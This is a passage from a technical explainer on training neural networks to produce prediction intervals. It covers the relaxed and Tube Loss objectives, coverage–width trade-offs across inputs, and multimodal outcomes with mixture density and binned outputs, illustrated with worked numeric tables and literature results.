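| Outside the interval | +(1 − α)W | +(1 − α)(Y − m) |
| Inside the interval | −αW | −α(Y − m) |

At the 90% level, each miss widens the interval by 0.9W and each covered outcome narrows it by 0.1W. These changes cancel when there are nine covered outcomes for every miss, which is 90% coverage. How far a miss falls outside the interval doesn't affect how much the interval widens.

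Training moves the interval's midpoint towards missed outcomes and away from covered ones, in proportion to their distance from it. Once coverage is right, these movements cancel when the missed and covered outcomes have the same mean. This condition tends to widen intervals when outcomes are skewed. If an interval misses only the long upper tail, the missed outcomes have a higher mean than the covered ones, so training moves the interval upwards until it also misses enough of the common low outcomes to make the means equal. This explains why, without a width penalty, the relaxed loss gave wider intervals than ordinary quantile regression in Pouplin and colleagues' test with skewed noise.

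Their width penalty adds λW²/2 to the loss. This narrows the interval by a further 2λW at each step and lowers coverage by 2λ, which is the amount by which they raise the target. If M is the mean of all outcomes at the input and M_in the mean of those inside the interval, setting both slopes to zero now gives

m = M + (1 − α)(M − M_in) / (2λ)

The larger λ is, the closer the midpoint lies to the mean. For the exponential delays, the 90% interval changes as follows.

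| λ | Interval, minutes | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 to 39.3 | 38.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 29.8 | 29.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 to 27.1 | 26.7 |
| 0.76 | 0 to 23.0 | 23.0 |
| Without limit | −3.0 to 23.0 | 26.1 |

The penalty can produce the shortest interval only at the right value of λ, which depends on the shape of the distribution. A weak penalty leaves the interval too high, and a very strong one makes it symmetric about the mean, like a Gaussian interval.

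On the twelve real data sets, the penalised loss and ordinary quantile regression produced intervals of similar width, but the penalised loss came closer to the 90% coverage target. It missed by 0.93 percentage points on average, compared with 1.45 for quantile regression and 2.88 for the quality-driven loss. Pouplin and colleagues suggest that quantile regression has two sources of error, since a mistake in either quantile changes the coverage.

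### Tube Loss

Under the relaxed loss, a miss twice as far from the midpoint moves the midpoint twice as much, so a few extreme outcomes can displace the interval. Anand and colleagues' Tube Loss uses distances to the bounds instead of their product. It splits the interval at a dividing point, D = rU + (1 − r)L, where r is a number between 0 and 1 that the forecaster chooses. The loss for an outcome Y is

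- (1 − α)(Y − U) if Y is above the interval
- α(U − Y) if Y is inside, between D and U
- α(Y − L) if Y is inside, between L and D
- (1 − α)(L − Y) if Y is below the interval

Raising U slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 1−α for each outcome above the interval and increases it at a rate of α for each outcome between D and U. At the 90% level, these effects cancel when there are nine outcomes between D and U for every one above the interval. The same ratio applies at the lower end, so overall coverage is 90%. As with the pinball loss, moving a missed outcome further from the interval does not change these rates.

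Lowering r moves the dividing point down, so more of the covered outcomes fall in the upper part. The one-to-nine ratio then allows more misses above the interval and fewer below it, so both bounds move down. These ratios give the following 90% intervals for the exponential delays.

| r | Interval, minutes | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 to 47.0 | 46.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 to 33.6 | 32.9 |
| 0.22 | 0.5 to 30.0 | 29.4 |
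| 0.1 | 0.2 to 25.8 | 25.6 |

As r approaches zero, the interval approaches the shortest one. For symmetric outcomes, the default, r = 0.5, gives the equal-tailed interval, but for these delays it gives an interval more than 50% wider.

In their main test of r, Anand and colleagues simulated outcomes with strongly right-skewed noise (a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom) and aimed for 80% coverage. Lowering r from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the mean interval width by 21.8%, from 6.47 to about 5.06, with almost no change in coverage. But the exact equal-tailed 80% interval for this noise is only 5.67 wide, so the reduction relative to ideal quantile regression is about 11%. The shortest possible 80% interval is 4.63 wide.

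### A jump that gradient descent ignores

When r is not 0.5, the loss jumps at the dividing point, because an outcome there is closer to one bound than to the other. Anand and colleagues say the jump caused no problems in training. Their proof of correct coverage considers only changes to the bounds so small that no outcome crosses the dividing point. Larger changes can lower the average loss further. For the exponential delays with r = 0.1, the interval from 1.8 to 30.3 minutes has a lower expected loss than the one in the table, although it covers only 79% of delays.

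Gradient descent still settles on the interval with 90% coverage, because the jump does not affect the slopes. In the ten-point problem this made training fail, but Tube Loss depends on it. A search that compares loss values, such as simulated annealing, could end up with too little coverage.

### Outliers and benchmarks

To test the effect of outliers, Anand and colleagues simulated 3,000 outcomes with even noise around a curve, then added 60 more with values multiplied by ten. They set a target coverage of 80%. With the relaxed loss, the bounds were far from the true interval and crossed at one point. With Tube Loss and r = 0.3, the bounds almost matched the true interval.

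The result fits how the two losses treat distant misses, but the comparison favoured Tube Loss because Anand and colleagues set the width penalty to zero for both methods. The penalty is an optional refinement for Tube Loss, while Pouplin and colleagues consider it necessary for their loss to produce narrow intervals.

Anand and colleagues also compared the methods on the twelve data sets that Pouplin and colleagues had used. On each data set, they counted as best the method with the narrowest intervals among those with average coverage of at least 90%. They report nine wins for Tube Loss and three for ordinary quantile regression, but their published averages give eight and four, because quantile regression also reaches 90% coverage on the protein data, with narrower intervals.

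Under this rule, the penalised relaxed loss could not win on any of the ten data sets where its average coverage was slightly below 90%, often by only about one percentage point. On width alone, Tube Loss gave narrower intervals than the relaxed loss on six data sets, equal ones on three and wider ones on three.

Tube Loss also took about half as long to train as quantile regression in most of the paper's tests. But the quantile regression baseline used a separate network for each quantile, and training one network that outputs both quantiles would remove much of the difference.

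### One shift for every input

Anand and colleagues try values of r from 0.1 to 0.9 and choose one for each data set. The best values were 0.1 for the protein data, 0.5 for wine and 0.9 for building energy. Ideally, they would match r to the skew at each input, but a real data set may have too few outcomes near any given input to estimate the skew reliably.

A single r is a problem when the direction of the skew changes, as it does on the A20. Suppose half the inputs have exponential delays, with a long upper tail, and the other half have the mirror image, with a long lower tail. Using r = 0.3 for the mirrored outcomes has the same effect as using 0.7 for the original ones. The ideal 90% intervals then have the following widths.

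| Method | Width, long upper tail | Width, long lower tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube Loss, r = 0.3 | 32.9 | 76.8 | 54.8 |
| Tube Loss, r = 0.5 | 46.1 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| Equal-tailed quantiles | 29.4 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| Relaxed loss, λ = 0.76 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 |

The best single value of r is 0.5, which gives intervals 57% wider than those from ordinary quantile regression. A forecaster who knew when the skew reversed could use a different r for each time of day, but would then be supplying information the network was supposed to learn.

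The relaxed loss treats skew in either direction alike, so one λ works for both. But the best λ depends on the shape of the distribution, so a single value would be a compromise if some inputs were strongly skewed and others only mildly. The loss also remains sensitive to outliers. The quality-driven loss and Su and colleagues' scaled bounds do not fix how misses are split between the two bounds, so they can adapt to skew in either direction, but they control coverage only across a batch.

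## How coverage and width trade off across inputs

When a loss controls coverage only across a batch, training can give some inputs more coverage than others. Which inputs get more depends on how much wider each one's interval must be to gain an extra percentage point of coverage.

### The price of a higher nominal level

Raising the nominal coverage from 90% to 99% widens a Gaussian interval by 57%, from 3.29 to 5.15 standard deviations. For a log-normal outcome whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the same change widens the equal-tailed interval by about 160%, from 4.99 to 13.07. If every value in a fixed range were equally likely, the increase would be 10%.

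The difference comes from the probability density at the bounds. If the density at a bound is f, capturing a small extra probability p means moving that bound outwards by about p/f. In a long tail, the last few per cent of outcomes are spread over a wide range, so f is low and each extra percentage point of coverage adds a lot of width. Between the 90% and 99% levels, the density at the upper bound falls to about a seventh of its value for the Gaussian and to about an eighteenth for the log-normal.

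| Increase in coverage | Extra width, Gaussian with standard deviation 1 | Extra width, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 91% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 98% to 99% | 0.50 | 2.92 |

For the log-normal, raising coverage from 98% to 99% adds more than half the width of the entire 90% interval. For the exponential delays, halving the miss rate always adds 6.9 minutes to the shortest interval. Widening the interval by 6.9 minutes raises coverage from 90% to 95%, but only from 98% to 99%.

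At high coverage levels, a small shortfall in coverage can make intervals much narrower, which can look like an improvement. If a network's 99% intervals for the log-normal outcome covered only 98% of cases, they would be 22% narrower than the correct intervals.

### The same density at every bound

With many inputs, a forecaster who wants the smallest average width can also choose how much width to give each input. Suppose that inputs A and B are equally common, that the outcome distribution for each has a single peak, and that each has the shortest interval for its own coverage. Each interval then usually has the same density at both ends, f_A for A and f_B for B, because otherwise shifting the interval towards the denser end would capture more probability with the same width.

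Lowering the coverage at B by a small amount p narrows the interval there by p/f_B, and raising the coverage at A by the same amount widens the interval there by p/f_A. Marginal coverage does not change, but the average width falls whenever f_A is greater than f_B. Such exchanges keep reducing the average width until the density at the bounds is the same for every input.

The same condition follows from calculus. Let c(x) be the coverage at input x and W(c, x) the width of the shortest interval with that coverage. Minimising average width at a fixed marginal coverage means minimising

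E[W(c(X), X)] − μE[c(X)]

where μ is the price of coverage, the same for all inputs. The slope of W with respect to c is 1/f, so the minimum requires 1/f = μ at every input. Each interval then contains all the values with a density of at least 1/μ, and the forecaster sets μ so that marginal coverage is 1−α. Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Conformal Thresholded Intervals for Efficient Regression*, derive this rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests.

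The second row below shows the rule's result for the earlier example, where a quiet group has a standard deviation of 1 and an equally large noisy group has a standard deviation of 4.

| Intervals | Width, quiet | Width, noisy | Average width | Coverage, quiet | Coverage, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in each group | 3.29 | 13.16 | 8.22 | 90% | 90% |
| Narrowest average | 4.32 | 11.00 | 7.66 | 97% | 83% |

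With 90% coverage in each group, the density at the bounds is four times as high in the quiet group, so a small increase in coverage adds only a quarter as much width there as in the noisy group. Moving coverage to the quiet group reduces the average width by 7%. The forecaster knows no more about the outcomes than before, and the whole reduction comes from covering the noisy group less. The noisy group now has more than five times as many misses as the quiet one. This is nearly as uneven as the widened constant band, which covered 80% of the noisy outcomes.

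The rule can even leave a group uncovered. If only 5% of inputs are noisy and their standard deviation is more than about 6.5 times that of the rest, minimising average width gives the noisy inputs zero-width intervals and covers the others at 94.7%. Barber and colleagues used a 5% group with no coverage to show how little marginal coverage guarantees, and minimising width produces that outcome here.

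Luo and Zhou's simulation separates this saving from the benefit of fitting skew. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome has a triangular distribution whose density rises from zero at 0 to a peak at x. At the 90% level, the average width is 0.376 for equal-tailed intervals, 0.342 for the shortest intervals with 90% coverage at each input, and 0.317 for intervals with one density threshold. Switching from equal-tailed to shortest intervals reduces the width by 9% without lowering coverage at any input. Switching to one density threshold reduces it by another 7%, but changes the coverage at x to 1 − 0.3x², which falls from 100% at x = 0 to 70% at x = 1. About 42% of inputs end up with less than 90% coverage.

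To apply the rule to real data, Luo and Zhou divide the estimated distribution at each input into 100 slices of equal probability. Shorter slices have higher density, so they keep every slice shorter than a cutoff chosen on held-out data. They compared this with a method that uses the same estimated quantiles to look for the shortest 90% interval at each input. On one set of Facebook comment counts, the average size fell from 1.60 to 0.77, with about 90% coverage for both methods. On a small data set called star, the average size rose slightly, from 0.182 to 0.186.

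Luo and Zhou attribute the general gain in efficiency to "deprioritizing" inputs with large, uncertain ranges. But their method can also leave gaps inside a prediction set, so moving coverage between inputs may not explain the whole reduction on the Facebook data. Guo, Luo and Zhou (2026) say in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* that the thresholding method explicitly trades coverage for narrower sets. Their newer method keeps the same number of neighbouring slices at every input, so the estimated coverage is the same everywhere.

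### Which losses move coverage between inputs

The quality-driven loss measures coverage over a whole batch, so a network can reduce the loss by covering low-noise inputs more often and noisy inputs less often. Kabir and colleagues' loss also uses total coverage, but it penalizes targets that fall far outside their intervals, which discourages very narrow intervals on noisy inputs.

The quality-driven loss leaves out the widths of intervals that miss, so it favors misses in the noisy group slightly more than a loss that counts every width. With marginal coverage held at 90%, the best coverage is 82.8% in the noisy group and 97.2% in the other, compared with 83.1% and 96.9% when every width counts.

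The pinball loss, by contrast, sums a separate term for each example, so extra coverage in the quiet group does not offset a shortfall in the noisy one.

The shift can still occur when the loss has a separate term for each example. Suppose the loss is the interval's width plus a fixed penalty λ for a miss. At any input, widening the interval lowers the expected loss until the density at its bounds falls to 1/λ. This is the equal-density rule again, and in the two-group example a penalty of 25.8 reproduces the 97% and 83% split without any count over a batch. Bach (2025), in *A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs*, points out that a single penalty gives only marginal coverage, and that conditional coverage requires a penalty that varies with the input. Bach's method learns the prediction sets for all penalties at once, then selects a penalty for each input to reach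 the desired coverage.

The pinball loss avoids the problem because its penalty for a miss is proportional to the distance between the outcome and the bound. If the outcomes become four times as spread out, the widths and the miss distances both grow fourfold, so the best bounds stay at the same quantiles. A fixed penalty does not grow with the spread, so it is smaller relative to the width where intervals are wide.

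The relaxed loss of Pouplin and colleagues passes the same test, even with its width penalty. All its terms grow with the square of the spread, so a single penalty weight lowers coverage by the same amount at every input, and raising the target corrects the shortfall at all of them. Pouplin and colleagues prove that the ideal solution has the right coverage at each input. A width penalty can therefore narrow the intervals without reducing coverage at noisy inputs.

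### Penalising the link between width and coverage

These results describe ideal networks with plenty of data. In practice, a network trained on the pinball loss can still produce intervals that contain the true outcome too rarely for some inputs. *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2021) adds a penalty to the training loss to correct this.

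Suppose every input has exactly 90% coverage. Learning that an interval is wide then tells us nothing about whether it will contain its outcome, so width and coverage are statistically independent. Write W for the width of an interval, and let V be 1 if the interval contains its outcome and 0 if it does not. Orthogonal quantile regression adds a multiple of

|Cov(W, V)| / √(Var(W) Var(V))

to the pinball loss. This is the size of the correlation between width and coverage, calculated over a batch with a smooth version of V. For the narrowest-average intervals in the two-group example, the correlation is −0.23, because the wide intervals miss more often. With 90% coverage in each group, it is zero. The true quantiles minimise the pinball loss and also have zero correlation, so with unlimited data the penalty does not change the right answer.

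Feldman and colleagues first tested the penalty on simulated data with a majority group of 80% and a noisier minority of 20%. Each example had 50 input features, one of which identified the group. The target coverage was 90%. The table gives averages over 30 random splits of the data.

| Training loss | Coverage, majority | Coverage, minority | Width, majority | Width, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
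| Pinball | 79.6% | 66.3% | 1.59 | 6.45 |
| Pinball with penalty | 87.2% | 82.6% | 1.62 | 9.18 |

The coverage gap between the groups fell from 13 points to 5. In the majority group, coverage rose by almost 8 points while width grew by only 2%, so the penalty must have improved the position of the bounds as well as the distance between them. Feldman and colleagues found that the penalty delayed overfitting, which let the network train for longer.

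The evidence from real data is more mixed. Feldman and colleagues trained networks on nine data sets, with and without the penalty, and used held-out data to bring marginal coverage to about 90% in both cases. On all nine, the penalty reduced the correlation but also widened the intervals, by between 6% and 175%. They also searched for the slab-shaped region of inputs with the lowest coverage. The gap between coverage there and overall coverage shrank on six data sets and grew on three, including the naval propulsion data, where the intervals became almost three times as wide.

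Part of the explanation may be that zero correlation between width and coverage does not guarantee equal coverage. A network's narrowest and widest intervals could contain the outcome too rarely and those in between too often, with no correlation overall. Feldman and colleagues also tried a penalty that detects any form of dependence, but the simple correlation penalty scored better on their metrics for most data sets, though its intervals were wider. Neither penalty can detect uneven coverage among inputs whose intervals have the same width, which for a constant band means all inputs.

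Pouplin and colleagues added the correlation penalty to their relaxed loss and compared the result with orthogonal quantile regression on nine data sets. For both methods, they lowered the penalty's weight until marginal coverage was close to 90%. The correlation was 25% to 89% weaker with the relaxed loss on eight of the nine data sets. They attribute this to its bounds not having to stay at fixed quantiles, which leaves more freedom to satisfy the penalty.

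The exception was the yacht data, where the correlation was 46% worse, with a standard error of 11 points. The broader measure of dependence was 18% worse there, with a standard error of almost 11 points, so that difference could be chance. The eight successes show that the relaxed loss is better at minimising the correlation penalty. They are weaker evidence of equal coverage, because the main measure of success was the same correlation that both networks were trained to minimise.

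### Narrow on average or equally reliable

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, note that aiming for the smallest average length may conflict with conditional coverage. Pouplin and colleagues also say there is usually a trade-off, and leave the choice to the user. That choice depends largely on how much harm results when an interval misses the true value, and whom it affects.

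Suppose a courier promises delivery windows. Arrival times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes on easy routes and 40 minutes on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each minute of window width costs the courier 2 cents in lost flexibility, and each missed window costs a flat $5 refund. Windows with 90% coverage on every route cost an average of $2.15 per delivery. The cheapest windows cover 97% of deliveries on easy routes and 82% on hard ones, and cost $2.03. For a company that pays all the costs itself and makes many deliveries, uneven coverage is a sensible way to save 5%.

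Customers on the hard routes may see it differently. If the courier advertises its windows as about 90% reliable, these customers will find that almost one in five fails, and better reliability on other routes doesn't help them. The same applies to a patient who receives an interval for a drug's effect, or to anyone else who acts on a single interval and trusts its stated reliability. Equal reliability is the better aim for them, even though no method can guarantee it without assumptions about the data.

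Equal reliability can also be the cheaper choice. Suppose that instead of a flat refund, the courier pays 40 cents for every minute that a delivery falls outside its window. Making the window end one minute later costs 2 cents and saves 40 cents times the probability of a later arrival. Extending the window therefore saves money until that probability falls to 5%, on easy and hard routes alike. The same reasoning applies to the start of the window, so the cheapest window on every route is an equal-tailed 90% interval. The case for moving coverage away from noisy inputs thus depends on every miss being equally bad, whereas in many uses a large miss is worse than a small one.

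The extra weight that Amnuaypongsa and Songsiri put on large widths can move even more coverage away from the noisy inputs. In the two-group example, giving the quiet group's width half the weight of the noisy group's produces coverage of 98.5% for the quiet group and 81.5% for the noisy group. The noisy intervals shrink from 11.0 to 10.6, but the average width rises from 7.66 to 7.73. A grid operator using these intervals to set power reserves would save on reserves for volatile days but be more likely to run short on those days. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of a shortage, which interval width and coverage do not measure.

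Pouplin and colleagues suggest that, for estimating a robot arm's distance from a target, narrow intervals may help locate the target more accurately, while even coverage may help prevent specific failures. Even coverage matters more if the arm works near people and the positions where its distance is hardest to estimate are also the most dangerous.

In *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, Wang and Dobriban (2026) choose the coverage for each input to minimise the worst-case expected loss from the resulting decision, while keeping average coverage at the target. In one experiment, a network classified chest X-rays, and the possible actions included antibiotics, quarantine and further tests. When the penalty for severe mistakes was raised to ten times its original value, the method almost eliminated them, whereas an earlier method that ignored outcomes outside the prediction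 set did not. Some of the benefit came from a better rule for choosing the action, because that rule also reduced losses with ordinary prediction sets when the miss rate was 5% or more.

*Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents a method for forecasters who know which groups matter. It minimises the average interval width while requiring the right coverage in each named group. If the quiet and noisy groups are both named, coverage returns to 90% in each and the average width returns to 8.22. Coverage can still shift from some inputs to others within a group, so the method protects only the coverage of each named group as a whole.

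## Outcomes with several peaks

The equal-density rule in the previous section assumed that the outcomes for each input have a single peak. Some outcomes are multimodal, meaning they have several peaks, such as the drives through a traffic light that take either 40 or 90 seconds. Kabir and colleagues argue that learned bounds can fit the shape of the uncertainty, but this is only partly true for multimodal outcomes.

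### Two peaks and one interval

Suppose that half the outcomes at some input follow a Gaussian centred at −3 and the other half a Gaussian centred at 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 0, but outcomes near 0 almost never occur. The overall variance is 3² + 0.5² = 9.25, which gives a standard deviation of 3.04.

| 90% prediction | Range | Total length | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
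| Gaussian interval | −5.00 to 5.00 | 10.0 | almost 100% |
| Equal-tailed interval | −3.64 to 3.64 | 7.28 | 90% |
| Two separate pieces | −3.82 to −2.18 and 2.18 to 3.82 | 3.29 | 90% |

The equal-tailed interval is also the shortest single interval here, so quantile regression and an ideal width-minimising loss have the same target. Learned bounds remove the Gaussian interval's excess coverage and 27% of its width. But the stretch between the two pieces makes up 60% of the learned interval and contains only 5% of the outcomes. A better loss or more data would not help, because a lower and an upper bound cannot describe a gap between them.

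If every input had outcomes of this shape, a forecaster could get the same 27% reduction in width without learned bounds, by using a mean-variance network and replacing the usual multiplier of 1.645 with 1.20.

The equal-tailed and shortest intervals differ at low nominal levels. The equal-tailed 40% interval runs from −2.87 to 2.87, which cuts through both peaks and includes the whole gap between them. The shortest 40% interval is only 1.28 wide and covers most of one peak and none of the other.

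### The highest-density region

The two pieces in the table form a highest-density region, the set of all values whose probability density is at least a threshold t. The forecaster sets t so that the region has total probability 1−α. In this example, t is 0.103, while the density is 0.399 at each peak and almost zero in the middle. Unlike the single shared threshold in the previous section, t can differ between inputs, so each input can have 90% coverage.

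No set with the same coverage has a smaller total length than this region. Every value outside the region has a lower density than every value inside, so replacing part of the region with an equally probable part from outside would add more length than it removed.

The saving in length depends on how far apart the peaks are. If they were centred at −1 and 1, the region would still have a small gap, but it would be only about 2% shorter in total than the shortest single interval.

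A highest-density region can also omit a rare peak. If the upper peak in the original example held 6% of the outcomes instead of half, the 90% region would run from about −4.0 to −2.0 and leave that peak out. The equal-tailed interval would run from −3.8 to 2.5, which includes a large empty stretch but does show that high values are possible.

A forecaster needs an estimate of the density to find the region, and a network that outputs only two bounds does not provide one. *Super-Level-Set Regression* (2026) cautions that learning a whole conditional distribution is hard to scale and calibrate, much as Pouplin and colleagues objected to learning every quantile. Three kinds of network output can provide the density estimate.

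### Mixture density networks

Bishop's mixture density network outputs several Gaussians and adds them together. Each component has a weight w, a centre μ and a width s. A softmax function makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1, and an exponential function keeps the widths positive. With two components, the predicted density at an outcome Y is

p(Y) = w₁ N(Y; μ₁, s₁) + w₂ N(Y; μ₂, s₂)

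where N is the height of the Gaussian curve. The training loss is −ln p(Y), which for one component is the mean-variance network's loss plus a constant. In the two-peak example, the best single Gaussian has an average loss of 2.53 and the correct mixture has 1.42, so training rewards finding both peaks.

All these outputs depend on the input, so the number of peaks can change from one input to another. Bishop trained a network with three components on 1,000 points from a curve that doubles back on itself, so some inputs have one valid answer and others have three. The network gave nearly all the weight to one component where there was one answer, and comparable weights to all three in the middle of the range.

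Bishop's other test shows how averaging the peaks causes errors. A robot arm with two links can often reach a point with its elbow either up or down. Averaging the joint angles of these two positions straightens the arm, so its hand misses the target. With links 0.8 and 0.2 long, the best network trained on squared error had a root-mean-square position error of 0.058, compared with 0.005 for a mixture network with two components.

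Training such networks can be difficult. For each outcome, the slope of the loss with respect to a component's centre is

r(μ − Y) / s²

where r is the share of the predicted density at Y that comes from that component. If two components start out identical, they have equal shares and move together. In the two-peak example, both can settle at 0 with a width of 3.04, where the average slopes are zero and the mixture is just the ordinary Gaussian. The loss is nearly flat around this point, so small differences between the components grow slowly.

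In *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026) describe slow convergence and "mode collapse", in which one component covers several peaks. To fix this, they change the slope for each centre to r(μ − Y)/w. This removes the division by the variance, which also caused trouble in mean-variance networks, and strengthens the corrections to components with small weights. They report up to ten times faster convergence with almost no extra computation.

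A component can also become too narrow. If many training outcomes have exactly the same value, a component centred there can keep lowering the loss by shrinking, because its density at that value grows without limit. *Edge Selection for the Effective use of Piecewise-Constant Distributions* (2025) shows this with a mixture of log-normals. As one component narrowed, the gradients spiked and training broke down with invalid numbers, which happened reliably across runs. Adding a small constant to each width helps, as in *Deep Learning Framework for Enhanced Neutrino Reconstruction of Single-line Events* (2025), which applies such networks to data from an undersea telescope.

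When an outcome is far from every component, its densities can be so small that the computer rounds them to zero, which leaves the logarithm undefined. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) avoids this by adding the components on a logarithmic scale.

The forecaster must also choose the number of components. Bishop advises using at least as many as the largest number of separate answers any input can have. He expects a few extra to do little harm, since the network can give them almost no weight or make them overlap. Five components gave almost the same results as three on the curve that doubles back.

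### Binned outputs

A network can also treat regression as classification. The forecaster divides the range of outcomes into bins, and the network outputs a probability for each one. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the bin that contains the outcome. If the true bin probabilities are p₁, p₂, ... and the outputs are q₁, q₂, ..., the expected loss is

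−(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + ...)

which is lowest when every q equals the corresponding p. Dividing each probability by the width of its bin gives a density. In the two-peak example, the bin from 3 to 3.5 should receive 17% of the probability and the bin from 0 to 0.5 almost none. The network can represent any number of peaks without separate components that might merge.

However, this loss ignores the order of the bins. A network that puts all its probability in the bin next to the correct one scores as badly as one that puts it all at the far end of the range. *Multitask-Informed Prior for In-Context Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) describes a version that spreads each training outcome over the bins, which can give nearby bins some credit. The bins also limit the resolution. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) points out that quantile outputs avoid this problem.

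TabPFN, a network pre-trained on artificial tables, uses binned outputs. It takes a table of examples with known outcomes and predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. The third version has 5,000 bins by default, and a forecaster can calculate any quantile from their probabilities. According to its technical report, *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model had the lowest pinball loss on a collection of standard data sets, ahead of methods designed for quantile regression. So binning does not have to make the quantiles less accurate, although this test does not show how well the model finds separate peaks.

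### A gap between quantiles

Two quantiles don't show the gap between two peaks, but a longer list can. These are the correct quantiles for the two-peak example, excluding the median.

| Level | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | −3.42 | −3.13 | −2.87 | −2.58 | 2.58 | 2.87 | 3.13 | 3.42 |

The 30% and 40% quantiles are 0.29 apart, which implies an average density of 0.1/0.29 = 0.34 between them. The 40% and 60% quantiles are 5.16 apart, so the average density there is only 0.04. The gap is clearer at more closely spaced levels. The 49% and 51% quantiles are 3.95 apart, which implies a density of 0.005. Guo and colleagues use the same relationship between quantile spacing and density, and suggest choosing slices from shortest to longest when the best set may have several pieces.

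A network that takes the quantile level as an input, as in simultaneous quantile regression, can predict as many quantiles as the forecaster wants. TabICLv2, another pre-trained network for tables, outputs 999 quantiles at once, from 0.1% to 99.9%. *TabICLv2* (2026) explains how its developers correct any quantiles that cross and then build a full distribution from them.

The pinball loss only weakly constrains quantiles inside a gap, however. For the median in the two-peak example, the slope of the expected loss stays between −0.01 and 0.01 from −1.97 to 1.97, because almost no outcomes lie there. A network can therefore place its middle quantiles almost anywhere in the gap with little increase in loss, and spacing them too closely makes the gap look less empty than it is.

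Forecasting models usually provide fewer levels. The nine quantiles of Moirai 2.0 could show two equal peaks, but not an upper peak that holds 6% of the outcomes, because all nine would lie in the main peak. The 21 quantiles of Chronos-2 extend to the 99% level, so a few could fall in the smaller peak. The first Moirai and Toto 1.0 output mixture distributions, which can have several peaks. Sundial produces sample forecasts, which a user can check for clusters.

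### Experiments with separate pieces

In *Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection*, Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues (2026) simulated outcomes with two equal peaks 4 units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. They used 200 examples for training, 100 to adjust the prediction sets and 200 for testing, with a coverage target of 80%. A constant-width band was 4.82 wide and covered 76% of outcomes, while intervals from learned quantiles were 4.67 wide and covered 80%. Two methods that can split a prediction set into separate pieces had total lengths of 2.06 and 2.07 and covered 82% and 83%.

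These results are close to the ideal lengths of 4.67 for a single 80% interval and 2.05 for two pieces. But the model that produced the separate pieces was a mixture of Gaussians, so it had the right form for these data. The experiment shows how much the shape of the set matters when the density estimate is good, but not whether a neural network can learn that density.

In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, Park, Park and Chang (2026) tested this with TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. They simulated three kinds of data with two peaks and gave each model 512 examples. They formed highest-density regions and single intervals from the same predicted distributions, then used another 1,024 examples to bring both to about 95% coverage. The table gives average total lengths over ten runs.

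| Data | Model | Separate pieces | Single interval from quantiles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal peaks, far apart | TabPFN-3 | 1.28 | 2.92 | 56% |
| Equal peaks, far apart | TabICLv2 | 1.48 | 2.94 | 50% |
| Unequal peaks | TabPFN-3 | 1.14 | 1.64 | 31% |
| Unequal peaks | TabICLv2 | 1.34 | 1.65 | 19% |
| Peak weights vary with the input | TabPFN-3 | 1.25 | 1.68 | 26% |
| Peak weights vary with the input | TabICLv2 | 1.46 | 1.73 | 15% |

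A method that searches for the shortest single interval did no better than the one based on quantiles, so the reduction in length comes from leaving out the gap between the peaks. If the distribution were known exactly, the lengths for the equal peaks would be 1.18 with separate pieces and 2.89 with a single interval. TabPFN-3 came within about 8% of the ideal length for separate pieces, and TabICLv2 within about 26%.

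Before the adjustment on held-out data, TabICLv2's regions for the equal peaks covered 98% of outcomes and had a total length of 2.18. TabPFN-3's regions were already close to the target, covering 95% with a total length of 1.27. TabICLv2's regions may be longer because it spread some of its quantiles across the gap between the peaks, which the flat pinball loss would allow, but other differences between the models could also explain this.

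Converting the output to a density can also affect the result. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) interpolates an earlier TabPFN's bins onto 200 evenly spaced points, which smooths out any peak or gap narrower than the spacing.

Wu and colleagues also point out that an entire piece of the set disappears when the threshold rises past the top of a lower peak. A small error in the threshold or in a peak's estimated height can therefore change the set abruptly, whereas a small error in a quantile usually moves an interval's end only slightly. They reduce this instability by fitting a smooth curve to the estimated set size at different thresholds.

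### When one interval is enough

A single interval is easier to read and act on than several separate ones. Pouplin and colleagues list the interval's simple interpretation among the strengths of quantile regression. Guo and colleagues also prefer one contiguous interval where possible, because thresholding the slices often produces highly fragmented sets. Some fragments may reflect errors in the estimated density, and a user can't easily tell which gaps are real.

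Many decisions don't depend on the gap between the peaks. A driver who has to arrive on time needs to allow for the red light, and would leave at the same time even knowing that few trips take 65 seconds. The gap matters when someone might act on a value inside it, as with the robot arm, or when each peak calls for a different preparation.

Many outcomes may have just one peak. In the neutrino study, a single Gaussian was enough for each quantity the network estimated. Park and colleagues simulated six kinds of data with one peak. On these, the highest-density regions, which can split into separate pieces, were longer than the quantile intervals in 9 of 12 comparisons, by up to 10%. The team's tests on real data did not include single intervals, so the results do not show how often separate pieces would help in practice.

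Several peaks can also mean that an input is missing. The two groups of driving times at the traffic light would separate if the network had an input for whether the light would be green or red. In the two-peak example, an input that identified the correct peak would reduce the 90% prediction to a single interval 1.64 wide, half the total length of the two pieces.

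## How prediction intervals are scored

Test data contain only one outcome for each interval, so a forecaster cannot directly check whether a particular 90% interval had a 90% chance of containing the outcome. Researchers instead score many intervals together, and the choice of score can change which method ranks best.

### Coverage and width on test data

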